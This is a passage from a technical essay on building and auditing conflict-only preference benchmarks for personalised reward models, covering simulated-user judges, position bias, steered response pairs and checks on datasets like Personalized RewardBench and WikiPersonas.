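On the same 204 comparisons, the judges agreed with each other 81.4% of the time but with the authors only 73.5% of the time on average. This could be because people's choices are noisier, or because the judges make the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured shared mistakes by having six language models answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance. Comparing one judge with another can't reveal errors that both make.

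### How response order creates false conflicts

A persona-prompted judge may also change its choice when the order of the two responses is swapped. To limit this effect, Puech and colleagues presented each comparison in both orders, and with the labels A and B assigned both ways. The judge favoured the same response in all four versions for only 54% to 55% of comparisons. On average, it had a modest preference for the first response, enough to make an otherwise undecided student choose it 56% to 62% of the time.

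Suppose Ruth and Jonas have the same preference on a close pair, and the judge picks whichever response comes first. If the developer puts A first for Ruth and B first for Jonas, the judge returns opposite choices and the filter keeps the pair. If the order is the same for both users, the judge returns the same choice for both, which could hide a real disagreement on another pair. It is safer to ask the judge about each user in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

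Puech and colleagues average the results from the two orders instead. This cancels a constant preference for the first position, but not order effects that differ from one comparison to the next. When they compared the two orders, reliability was at least 0.94 for a student's overall preferences and between 0.82 and 0.87 for preferences specific to one question. A conflict-only set depends on choices about single questions, so it is more exposed to order effects than a ranking of each student's favourite styles.

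TutorDuel stores probabilities and draws each student's choice at random from them, so two draws from the same student on the same comparison match about 70% of the time. This is closer to human behaviour than a fixed rule, although the randomness comes from the judge's uncertainty about the student rather than from the student changing their mind.

### One model family in several roles

Simulation becomes circular when related models make the users' choices and then take the test. Suppose a simulator predicts Ruth's choices correctly 75% of the time. A model from the same family also predicts 75% of them and makes exactly the same mistakes, so it scores 100% against the simulator's labels. An unrelated model that is right about Ruth 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, scores only

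$$0.85\times0.75+0.15\times0.25=67.5\%$$

The better model of Ruth would lose by more than 30 points. Real model families don't share every mistake, but sharing some biases the comparison in the same direction.

In DnD, the role-playing dataset that accompanies ELIP, GPT-4o wrote the fantasy characters, the situations and the three possible actions in each, and then chose an action for every character. The personalisation method in *FaST* uses the same model to list the features that distinguish the actions, then learns how much each user values each feature. The method predicted 69.4% of choices correctly, compared with 63.9% for an ordinary reward model fine-tuned separately for each user.

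The features may have helped because they describe the characters' tastes well, or because GPT-4o listed criteria it had already used to write the actions and choose between them. An older method using the same features scored 66.5%, so this can't explain why the new method scored higher than the older one.

Perspective has a related problem because it uses reward models trained on GPT-4's choices to evaluate the responses that personalised systems write. If GPT-4 misunderstands a persona, the error affects both the training data and the evaluation. As a check, Kim and colleagues also tested their method on choices by six real PRISM users.

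The overlap is smaller when different model families make the choices, write the responses and take the test, though Zerhoudi's results suggest some would remain. Another approach bases the simulation on a real person's behaviour. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model a person's earlier judgements and has it predict first whether that person would have a preference, then which response they would prefer. The first prediction allows for ties, which most simulated users lack. But this simulator is a personalised model with context pairs in its prompt, so its labels could favour other models that work the same way.

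### Can an unrealistic simulation still rank methods?

Zollo and colleagues compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to develop image recognition systems. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but that progress on ImageNet still carried over to real applications. They do not claim that their simulated users behave like people, and on this view a simulation can get many individual choices wrong as long as the methods that do best on it also do best with people.

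TutorDuel offers some support, since Puech and colleagues' own method, CODuel, came first under both judges. The table shows how well each method chose which teaching styles to show, on a scale from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best possible ones. The first score in each cell is with gpt-6-luna as the judge, and the second is with Jev.

| Method | How it learns | Eight new profiles | Combined traits | Traits plus quirks |
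|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | From earlier users, then the current one | 48 / 59 | 44 / 55 | 46 / 53 |
| COLDB | From groups of similar users | 22 / 41 | 38 / 43 | 38 / 40 |
| HierTS | From the average of earlier users, then the current one | 23 / 20 | 37 / 44 | 38 / 29 |
| CoLSTIM | From the current user only | 33 / 44 | 28 / 39 | 28 / 40 |
| RUCB | From everyone's choices pooled | 17 / 15 | 32 / 39 | 34 / 27 |

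The order of the other methods is less stable. Among students with quirks, CoLSTIM is last when gpt-6-luna is the judge but tied with COLDB for second when Jev is. The team also retuned the methods and replaced the model that rated how well each style suits a question, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, a clear lead seems more likely to survive a change of simulator than a lead of a few points.

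In a study by Kirk and colleagues, simulated participants reproduced people's broad ranking of four models but predicted individual judgements poorly. However, the clearest difference between the models was that people preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic model and to one with personal information in its prompt. A simulator can reproduce that difference by predicting what most people like. The model fine-tuned on individual preferences was only marginally better than the one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and a conflict-only set is meant to measure this smaller, personal difference.

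Zerhoudi found that a simulator's general biases partly cancel out in differences between countries, because 65% of the models' shared error was the same in every country. But they don't cancel out in a conflict filter. Suppose Ruth's true gap between A and B is 1 and Jonas's is −1, and the simulator adds 1.5 to both because it overrates long responses. The gaps become 2.5 and 0.5, so both simulated users choose A and the filter discards a real conflict. The same bias can turn true gaps of −0.5 and −2.5 into 1 and −1, which creates a false conflict.

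A small amount of human data might reduce such biases. When Zerhoudi measured each question's bias in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, the average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Zerhoudi tested this correction on survey answers, and nobody has shown that it works as well for choices between chatbot responses.

To support the defence, researchers would need to test the same personalised reward models on conflicts between simulated users and on conflicts between real people, and find that the models rank in the same order on both. Testing many models would help, because two rankings of four models match by chance one time in 24. Using several kinds of simulator would also help. Researchers should compare the gaps between the models' scores as well, because *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that synthetic users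 and judges may make systems look more capable than they are.

The evidence is mixed. The same method performed best on all three of Dong and colleagues' datasets, including TL;DR, where humans made the choices. But Eldagla and colleagues' method worked well for invented users and found no measurable personal preferences in the unaltered data from real people.

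## Pairs built from synthetic or steered responses

A conflict filter keeps only pairs on which users disagree, and users rarely disagree about two ordinary answers from the same language model. If someone asks an assistant twice how to plan a week's meals, the two answers will probably be similar in length, structure and advice, so two users have little reason to choose differently. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they built *WikiPersonas*, a dataset of the likely preferences of 50 famous people. Sampling repeatedly from their model, Zephyr-7B, hardly changed the content of its answers. Raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random, didn't help much either.

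UltraFeedback lost about 94% of its pairs when Poddar and colleagues filtered it for UF-P-2, even though it collects responses from several models, which gives more variety. Some dataset builders therefore decide in advance which preference should divide the users, then use a prompt, a rubric or a change to the model's internal activations to push each response towards or away from it. This produces many pairs on which users disagree, but the responses can also differ in ways that have little to do with taste.

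### Four ways to write responses to order

The simplest method is to name opposing preferences in the prompt, as Joel Jang and colleagues did in 2023 for Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS). Dong and colleagues describe its three dimensions as expertise, informativeness and style. Each dimension has two opposing preferences, which gives eight combinations. A language model answers the same question twice, each time instructed to suit a different combination.

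Louis Castricato and colleagues published PERSONA in 2025. According to Tang and colleagues, it describes each simulated person by a list of attributes and takes its questions from PRISM. GPT-4 first answers a question without any information about the person, then revises the answer to suit them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that follows a user's rubric with one that avoids it. The rubric lists about five points that the user wants an answer to cover. A language model writes both responses from the same list, but the prompt for the second presents the points as things the user doesn't expect to see.

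Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, first have a model write many responses with a trait, such as formality, and many without it. They record the activations *h* at one layer of the model and average them over each group. The difference between the averages is the steering vector *v*, which they add to the activations when the model writes a new response:

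$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}},\qquad \tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the response away from the trait, so a builder could use one vector for both responses in a pair.

### Exaggerated contrast

Nearly every pair in P-SOUPS divides its users, and the design makes this almost inevitable. Suppose there is one user for each of the eight combinations of preferences, and each weighs the three dimensions equally. If two responses differ on one dimension, four users choose each response. If they differ on all three, each user chooses the response that matches at least two of their preferences, which again splits the users four to four. If they differ on two, two users choose each response and the other four are undecided.

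Dong and colleagues call the near-total disagreement an artifact of this construction. They consider P-SOUPS useful for benchmarking but warn that results on it may not generalise to real applications, where users agree more often.

Prompted pairs can also differ more than ordinary samples from the same model. Suppose Ruth's score for a response rises with its level of detail, and a prompted pair differs so much in detail that her score gap is 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she chooses the more detailed response 95% of the time. Two ordinary samples might give a gap of only 0.3, and then she chooses the more detailed one 57% of the time. A model that knew her taste exactly would predict her choices with these same accuracies. A high score on prompted pairs is therefore weak evidence of how much personalisation would help an assistant choose between its own drafts.

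Builders can reduce the contrast by asking for "somewhat more detail" or using a smaller α. They can check the result by comparing how much steered responses differ with how much ordinary samples differ, for example in length or reading level.

### Length, layout and keywords

Surface features cannot help a user-blind model on a conflict-only set with both users' labels, but a personalised model can still use them. If the detailed response is always longer, the model can learn to pick the longer one for Ruth without checking whether the extra text contains any detail. It would then recommend a response that is longer only because it repeats itself. Exchanging or reversing the profiles would not expose the problem, because the model's predictions still depend on Ruth's choices, even though it has learned to use length as a crude substitute for the detail she prefers.

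A likely example is in WikiPersonas, where GPT-4 chooses between responses on behalf of famous people. For the group made up of AI professors, it tends to pick the longer response. Tang and colleagues suggest that these choices reflect an assumption that professors want as much information as possible, and they found that words such as "expert" are unusually common in GPT-4's explanations. A model could do well on this group by learning to pick the longer response for professors.

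Keywords can be an even easier cue. When Zephyr wrote for a particular type of reader, it sometimes opened with a phrase such as "For our liberal audience", so the team used a script to delete such phrases. Cues that are part of the content are harder to remove. For a question about healthy versions of world cuisines, the response chosen for the actress Halle Berry, who follows a ketogenic diet, uses the word "keto" several times, while the rejected one offers vegan dishes. A model with information about her diet can find the right response by searching for "keto".

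Ordinary reward models also rely on such cues. To measure this, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, used simple rules to change a chosen response's formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content, then recalculated its lead over the rejected response. They scored each training example's sensitivity by how far the lead moved and how often the preference flipped, and gave sensitive examples less weight in training. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, this reweighting raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0%.

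When the team calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, accuracy on the same test fell to 38.5%. The examples that lead a model to take a shortcut change as it learns, so a builder cannot guarantee that a pair will be free of shortcuts for every future model.

The method also needs adapting for personalised models, because it treats length and tone as irrelevant. Jonas likes brevity, so an edit that makes the responses equally long would remove the reason for his choice. A better edit separates the preference from the feature that usually accompanies it. For Ruth, who likes detail, one could pad the short response with repetition until it is the longer of the two. If the model then picks it for her, it has learned to reward length rather than detail.

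### Unequal quality

One steered response may be better overall than the other. If response A's higher quality outweighs the difference in taste, Jonas chooses it too, even though the builder wrote B for him.

If both users judge the finished responses, the conflict filter removes this pair. But a builder who assumes that each user prefers the response written for them will record a false label for Jonas. A model that correctly predicts his choice will then be marked wrong. If the dataset contains only Ruth's label, the quality gap also helps user-blind models, since A is both the better response and the correct answer.

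A revision method such as PERSONA's is vulnerable to this problem because it revises only one response in the pair. The revision may have corrected mistakes in the original, or it may have made the answer worse, since, as Tang and colleagues note, information about a person in the prompt can influence a response too strongly. A fairer method would revise the neutral answer once for Ruth and once for Jonas, then pair the two revisions.

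### Avoiding one user's wishes

A response written to avoid what Ruth wants will suit Jonas if their preferences are natural opposites, such as detail and brevity. But many preferences concern content and have no such opposite. Suppose Ruth asks for help planning a trip to Lisbon and wants to know about costs and vegetarian restaurants, while Jonas is interested in museums and day trips. A response that avoids costs and vegetarian food may also leave out museums and day trips. Jonas could easily prefer the response written for Ruth, because it at least contains useful information.

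To create a conflict, the builder has to write the second response to fit Jonas's rubric and then confirm that he prefers it. The two users' rubrics may still overlap. If both users want to know how to get from the airport to the city, both responses should cover it, so that the responses differ only on points that the rubrics don't share.

### When steering fails or damages the text

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Language models rated each response from 0 to 100 on how clearly it showed the trait and how coherent it was. For each trait, the team tuned the layer and strength to make the trait as clear as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

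Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone worked well in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, tweet style and third-person perspective were among the least effective in both. Even with tuning, some vectors had almost no visible effect and others made the text incoherent. Incoherent text was more common with Qwen, while text that lacked the intended trait was more common with Llama.

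If the intended trait doesn't appear, the two responses are nearly alike, and any label based on the builder's intention is close to random. If steering garbles one response, both users choose the other, and the pair tests whether a model can recognise broken text.

A vector that works on one task may also fail on another. The team extracted its vectors from short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then applied the vectors to writing summaries and emails, and the strength of many traits changed considerably. Header structure and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much more visible. A builder should therefore check the trait on the kind of prompt the evaluation will use.

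Steering for a user with several preferences is harder still. When the team combined two vectors, average trait expression fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method. With Qwen, one method kept coherence at 97 but scored only 36.5 on trait expression. Another scored 56.4 on trait expression, but its coherence was 75.9, and the remaining three had coherence below 50. With four vectors, most methods left no visible sign of the requested traits. Language models gave all of these ratings, so they are a rough guide to what human readers would notice.

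Steering can also work as intended and still produce pairs that don't divide users. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) ran two controls that help detect this, although they aimed to personalise an assistant rather than build evaluation pairs. They took conversations in which a user had asked for changes to the model's first answer, and averaged the difference in activations between that answer and a later one to get the user's steering vector. A language model then chose between responses on behalf of 40 simulated users, and the team converted the wins into Elo ratings.

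The reversed-direction control compared responses with the user's vector added to responses with it subtracted. At the best setting for Qwen3-8B, the responses with the vector added led by about 240 Elo points, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 80% of comparisons. The other-user control replaced the user's vector with vectors from other users. The correct vector led by only 32 to 72 points across the settings tested, which means winning about 55% to 60% of comparisons. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the leads were about 282 points over the reversed direction and 37 to 105 points over other users' vectors.

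The difference suggests that much of each vector is not specific to the user. Most people who ask for a revision want a better answer, so the vectors probably share a component that improves answers for everyone. Adding a user's vector to one response and subtracting it from the other would then produce a good answer and a bad one, and both Ruth and Jonas would choose the good one. The reversed-direction control cannot detect this because reversing a general improvement also makes answers worse.

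Steering one response with Ruth's vector and the other with Jonas's would largely avoid the problem. If their vectors are *s* + *r* and *s* + *j*, where *s* is the shared component and *r* and *j* are the personal ones, *s* cancels out of the difference, leaving *r* − *j*. The evidence for a personal component is limited, because the other-user control covered only five target users. The team also proposed controls with random vectors and tests of general capability but reported no results for them.

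### Personalized RewardBench as a test case

Personalized RewardBench shows how several of these problems can combine. Ma and colleagues took questions, users' past posts and rubrics from LaMP-QA, a dataset for personalised question answering. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs, each from a different user. Both responses in a pair are at most 100 words long. The model was given the user's past posts when writing both, so even the rejected response may refer to the user's background.

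Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every response from 1 to 5. The team had responses rewritten if the annotators found faults in them, which changed 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. Each rating cell in the table lists the chosen responses' rating first, then the rejected responses' rating. The last column gives the best accuracy of any model that did not receive the user's profile.

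| Domain | Pairs | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to rubric | Best accuracy without profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 767 | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 | 72.36% |
| Lifestyle | 989 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 75.94% |
| Society and culture | 1,074 | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 | 75.51% |

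The rejected responses are worse on every measure of general quality in every domain. These gaps are much smaller than the gap in rubric fit, and the team concludes that the responses are of similarly high general quality and differ mainly in how well they fit the rubric. But a small, consistent difference in general quality is enough for a user-blind model to choose correctly.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The average helpfulness gap over all pairs is about 0.53 points, and the chosen responses are nearly always rated 5. If 53% of the rejected responses were rated one point lower than the chosen ones and the rest tied, a model that always picked the higher-rated response and guessed on ties would score about 76%. The best results without profiles, all from Gemini-3-Flash, are close to this.

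The calculation gives only one possible explanation. If the faults were larger but in fewer responses, quality would account for less of the accuracy. Most models also did better on lifestyle questions than on arts questions, even though the quality gaps are smaller for lifestyle. Since the annotators rated fit to the rubric as well as helpfulness, knowing what the user wanted may have lowered their helpfulness ratings, though this is a less convincing explanation for the lower factuality ratings.

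Ma and colleagues attribute the high accuracy without profiles to overlap between personal rubrics and what people generally value, such as clear structure and practical advice. Their example supports this. A doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor, and the rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation and suggests how to approach it. The rejected response discusses how to make the research more interesting but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor. Almost anyone asking this question would prefer the first response, so the pair tests whether a model can detect an unanswered question.

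When Gemini-3-Flash received the true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%. The team attributes the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that surface cues cannot reveal. The result shows that the labels follow the rubrics consistently, but the model was checking responses against the rubric used to write them, which is much easier than working out the rubric from someone's past posts.

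It is also unclear which model generated the responses, since the paper lists Gemini-3-Flash in the main text and Qwen2.5-32B in an appendix. If it was Gemini-3-Flash, the highest-scoring model was judging responses it had generated.

### What the artifact checks settle

The team ran three checks for stylistic shortcuts. The first used ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words between two texts. The chosen and rejected responses overlapped by 0.39 to 0.41, which the team takes as a sign of similar style. The chosen responses overlapped with the rubric by 0.30 to 0.34, and the rejected ones by 0.18 to 0.21.

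This second difference is to be expected if the chosen responses follow the rubric. But it also means that a model that has the rubric, or can guess it well, might find the chosen response by matching words. It would be useful to also report the accuracy of a rule that always picks the response with the higher overlap.

For the second check, the team trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone. One, using the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "but", was right 61% to 65% of the time. The other, using five measures including length and punctuation, was right 62% to 65% of the time. These results are well above the 50% expected by chance, though the team concludes that style does not reliably separate the responses.

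They may also understate the problem. The classifiers seem to have judged responses one at a time, while a reward model compares two. If the classifier's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the scores within a pair are independent, 65% on single responses corresponds to

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.65)\big)\approx 71\%$$

on pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Many reward models score about the same. This doesn't prove that they used style, because the classifiers learned from the benchmark's own labels and the general reward models did not. It does mean that a model trained on pairs made in this way could learn the style of a rubric-avoiding response.

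In the third check, Qwen2.5-32B paraphrased every response. The overlap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 0.404 to 0.344, while the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that these models did not depend on particular phrases. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing don't match the main results. Skywork's 8B model, for example, averages 62.0% in this check and 68.5% in the main results, a larger difference than any effect of the paraphrasing.

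Together, the checks make it unlikely that stock phrases explain the profile-free scores. They do not remove the quality gap, because a response that doesn't answer the question still doesn't answer it after paraphrasing. They also cannot show that users would disagree about the pairs, since each pair has only one user's label and nobody has shown that another user would choose the rejected response.

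For this reason, the effect of adding a profile is more informative than a model's total score. Putting past posts into the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the score without a profile. Adding a profile raised VPL, with Llama 3.1 8B, from 67.31% to 70.52% on lifestyle questions, still below the 75.94% that Gemini reached without one.

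### WikiPersonas and responses of similar quality

Tang and colleagues tried to get varied responses without telling the model, Zephyr, who the user was. They asked it to name a topic on which users might differ, such as diet, list types of user within that topic, and write a response for one of the types. They repeated this to get 50 candidate responses for each question.

Next, they ranked the candidates by a generic reward model's score and kept the 20 neighbouring responses whose scores were closest together. They grouped these into four clusters by meaning and took the response from each cluster that was farthest from the other clusters. Finally, GPT-4 chose among the four in a knockout tournament on behalf of each famous person.

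Half of each person's questions are personal questions, which that person might ask. The other half are divergent questions, which everyone in a group shares but should want answered differently. For divergent questions, the team gave Zephyr the true topic and the types of user, which in the diet group are vegan, gluten-free, paleo, Mediterranean and ketogenic. The team didn't tell Zephyr which person was asking, but did tell it what would divide the group, so exaggerated contrast is still possible.

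The reward filter addresses differences in response quality more directly than anything in Personalized RewardBench. But it can equalise only what the generic reward model measures, and four responses with similar scores may all be bad. The team acknowledges this, and adds that its method varies the content of responses much more than their style.

To check GPT-4's choices, nine friends of the authors chose on behalf of five of the famous people, with two annotators and ten questions for each. Their choices matched GPT-4's 78% of the time on average, from 70% for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres to 95% for Donald Trump. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.51 between the annotators and GPT-4 and 0.49 between the annotators themselves, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But all of these choices were guesses about what a celebrity would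 like, and the 50 questions came only from the politics and diet groups.

The results show why the two kinds of question need separate scores. The team counted a language model as correct when it gave the chosen response a higher average probability per token than the other response. When the prompt included two of a person's earlier questions and the responses they preferred, four models had average accuracies of 47% to 49% on personal questions and 49% to 50% on divergent ones.

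Training a separate model for each person worked much better, especially on divergent questions. When the team tested each model on other people, accuracy still improved on personal questions but not on divergent ones. Some of what the models learned from personal questions was therefore common to many people, even though the filter had selected responses with similar reward scores. VPL also did well on personal questions and poorly on divergent ones.

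A single model trained on many people's choices did best when given a written description of the person. With Zephyr, it scored 54% for new people without a description, 60% with one that Zephyr inferred from their past choices, and 65% with one that GPT-4 wrote from the person's name. Judging by the 54% score, general preferences seem to help less here than in Personalized RewardBench, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of model.

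WikiPersonas is still not a conflict-only set, because two people who answer the same divergent question may differ in both their chosen and rejected responses. A builder could create one by pairing the tournament winners of two people whose winners differ. GPT-4 would have to compare the two responses directly for each person, since a knockout winner among four responses has been compared with only two of the other three.

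### Checks before release

A builder who uses steered responses can catch most of these problems with the following checks:

1. *Have both users judge the finished pair.* Show the responses in both orders and keep the pair only if the users make opposite choices. Report how many pairs fail.
2. *Test models without the profile.* With both users' labels, the score should be 50%. If each pair has only one label, include a user-blind model trained on the same data as the personalised one.
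3. *Compare quality within each pair.* Ask people who haven't seen either profile which response is more accurate and which answers the question better. Report how often one response wins, because similar averages can hide a consistent difference.
4. *Fit a personalised model to surface features only.* Give a simple classifier the user's identity and the differences in length, layout and punctuation. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, the test can be passed without understanding the responses.
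5. *Separate preferences from their markers.* Pad some brief responses, or replace keywords with descriptions, and have the users judge the edited pairs again. Then see whether the model's predictions still match their choices.
6. *Test each steering vector on the final prompts.* Compare it with no steering, a random vector of the same size and another user's vector, and have people read a sample of the responses for damage.
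7. *Include ordinary responses.* Collect both users' choices on some unsteered pairs from the same model, and report accuracy on the conflicting ones separately. If the methods rank differently there, the steered pairs are a poor guide to which method would work best in an assistant.

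## Finding conflicts among real people's choices

Real people's choices avoid the problems of simulated users, but it is hard to build a conflict-only dataset from them. Two people seldom judge the same pair, and even when they do, a disagreement may only mean that one of them made a mistake.

### Predicted controversy in place of observed conflict

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, that tries to get around the lack of shared pairs. It draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own questions. Each pair has only one person's label, so the team looked for pairs on which people would probably disagree. It applied three filters:

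1. *Active users.* Keep users with at least five preference pairs, since the benchmark needs some pairs as context and others as targets.
2. *Personalisable prompts.* GPT-4o-mini decides whether two reasonable people could disagree about which response is better. This removes requests such as sorting a list of numbers.
3. *Disagreement among judges.* Five language models each choose between the two responses, in both orders. Drop the pair if all five agree.

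The table shows how many pairs remained after each filter, with the number of users in brackets.

| Step | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Active users | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Personalisable prompts | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Disagreement among judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

(The paper also gives 720 as the final number of PRISM users, but its training, validation and test groups add up to 723.)

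In the second filter, GPT-4o-mini's decisions matched hand-made labels 83% of the time after the team gave it some worked examples. The third filter keeps a pair if even one judge dissents, though the paper describes the surviving pairs as having "high disagreement".

The resulting set also contains comparisons without conflict, as the accuracies below show. The accuracies are percentages, with Llama 3.1 8B first and Llama 3.3 70B second. The team ran VPL and PAL only with the 8B model.

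| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 53.70 / 56.69 | 52.80 / 54.35 |
| Same judge with SynthesizeMe, best version | 61.62 / 61.97 | 55.24 / 57.76 |
| GPO | 56.69 / 58.10 | 56.48 / 55.65 |
| VPL | 54.93 / – | 58.23 / – |
| PAL | 56.69 / – | 54.23 / – |
| Fine-tuned reward model, user-blind | 68.31 / 71.48 | 64.29 / 63.50 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe, best version | 69.72 / 72.18 | 63.11 / 64.03 |

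SynthesizeMe uses a language model to generate possible reasons for a user's past choices, keeps those that help predict the user's other choices, and turns them into a written persona. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preference profiles.

SynthesizeMe improved the judge by up to 8 points, but an ordinary reward model with no information about the user beat every personalised method that was not built on that model. Part of the reward model's advantage comes from training on the unfiltered data, which contain many more pairs. Adding personas to the reward model changed its reported accuracy by at most 1.4 points, well within the margin of error on Chatbot Arena.

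As on other mixed sets, the user-blind model's error rate *m* limits how often users can disagree on the pairs. Two users drawn at random from a large group would disagree on at most a fraction 2*m*(1 − *m*) of the pairs, which is about 41% for Chatbot Arena and 46% for PRISM. This assumes that the person who labelled a pair is typical of the people who might have judged it.

### Why judges disagree

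Language models can disagree about a pair because it is hard to judge. Suppose one response is better by everyone's standards, but recognizing this requires checking a calculation, and each of the five judges picks the better response 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five agree on only 33% of such pairs (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). The filter keeps the other two-thirds, and a model can score well on them by being good at arithmetic.

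Judges also disagree when two responses are nearly equal. If each judge chose at random, the filter would keep 94% of these pairs. People are probably inconsistent on them too, so the filter disproportionately keeps pairs with unreliable labels. Real judges share some biases and would agree more often than these figures suggest, but the direction of the effect is the same.

The filter can also remove real conflicts. If all five judges like detail, they will agree on a pair that would divide Ruth and Jonas. The third filter removed a request for films similar to the video game Factorio, which seems clearly a matter of taste. The team wanted the filter to remove mistaken or malicious choices as well as obvious pairs, but a user who rejects a response that all five judges prefer may just have unusual preferences.

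### Several people judging the same responses

A developer can observe conflicts directly when several people have chosen among the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of its prompts.

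Each person chose one response out of four. If Ruth chose A and Jonas chose B, then Ruth prefers A to B and Jonas prefers B to A, so A and B form a conflicting pair for these two users. This is the only pair they are known to disagree on, because neither ranked the responses they didn't choose. Suppose that of ten people, four choose A, three choose B, two choose C and one chooses D. Then 35 of the 45 possible pairs of people have different favourites, and each gives one conflicting pair of responses. But only the seven people who chose A or B have a known preference between those two.

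The responses have to differ in ways that people care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that appeals to their faith, and others a secular one. If every response is secular, the data cannot show this difference in preference.

To see how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and compared the values in the responses people preferred with those in responses from 21 language models. The comparison used two dimensions from research on global values, traditional versus secular and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People varied widely on both, but the models' English responses leaned towards secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four responses independently,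 at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

To get more varied responses, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, which makes a response less likely if the set already contains a similar one. They asked one model to write several responses together and to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. For each opening prompt in Community Alignment, three responses came from this method and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response.

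The method also made preferences easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel PRISM's prompts according to each value and trained models on the labels. Models trained on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models, expressed the chosen value hardly more often than before training. Models trained on negatively correlated responses from a single model beat the untrained version in around 70–90% of comparisons. Filtering PRISM for conflicts would therefore probably yield few about these values, even if everyone had judged the same pairs.

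Asking the model for diverse values mildly steers it, so its responses may differ from one another more than an assistant's ordinary drafts. But the model didn't write them for particular people, and the people made their own choices. Repeating Eldagla and colleagues' comparison on only the conflicting pairs in Community Alignment would show whether including the pairs people agreed on had hidden any personal preferences.

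### A test on images that divide people

The most direct published test of this kind is *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images from roughly 200 people. About 15 people rated each image on a slider from bad to excellent. One person's ratings of two images imply a choice between them, so any two people who rated the same two images can be checked for a conflict. A person who rates everything harshly doesn't distort this comparison, because the harshness affects both ratings.

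The team trained a model to predict a person's rating from the image, its prompt, the person's demographic details and a learned user embedding. For a new user, the model uses that user's ratings of 15 images to find the five training users with the most similar tastes, then blends their embeddings.

On pairs that people disagreed about, the model was right 61.44% of the time for users in the training data and 55.23% for new users. A user-blind model, which ignores who is choosing, would score 50% on these pairs if the test includes both people's labels. On all pairs, the model's accuracy for new users was 66.31%, only 2 points above the best user-blind model in the comparison, so most of that accuracy came from predicting what people in general like.

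The 13,000 pairs behind the result for new users came from only 27 people. If accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be about 2 points, compared with 0.4 if the pairs were independent. The images also seem to come from different prompts, so some conflicts may be between a person who likes landscapes and one who likes fashion photographs. Choosing between two answers to the same question is a subtler problem for a language model.

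### How filtering concentrates mistakes

Conflict filtering makes labelling errors much more damaging. Let *c* be the true conflict share and *e* the probability that a label is wrong, meaning that it differs from the choice the user would normally make. Assume that errors are independent. The filter keeps a real conflict if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². It keeps an agreed pair if exactly one label is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The share of retained pairs that are real conflicts is therefore

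$$\frac{c\,[(1-e)^2+e^2]}{c\,[(1-e)^2+e^2]+(1-c)\,2e(1-e)}$$

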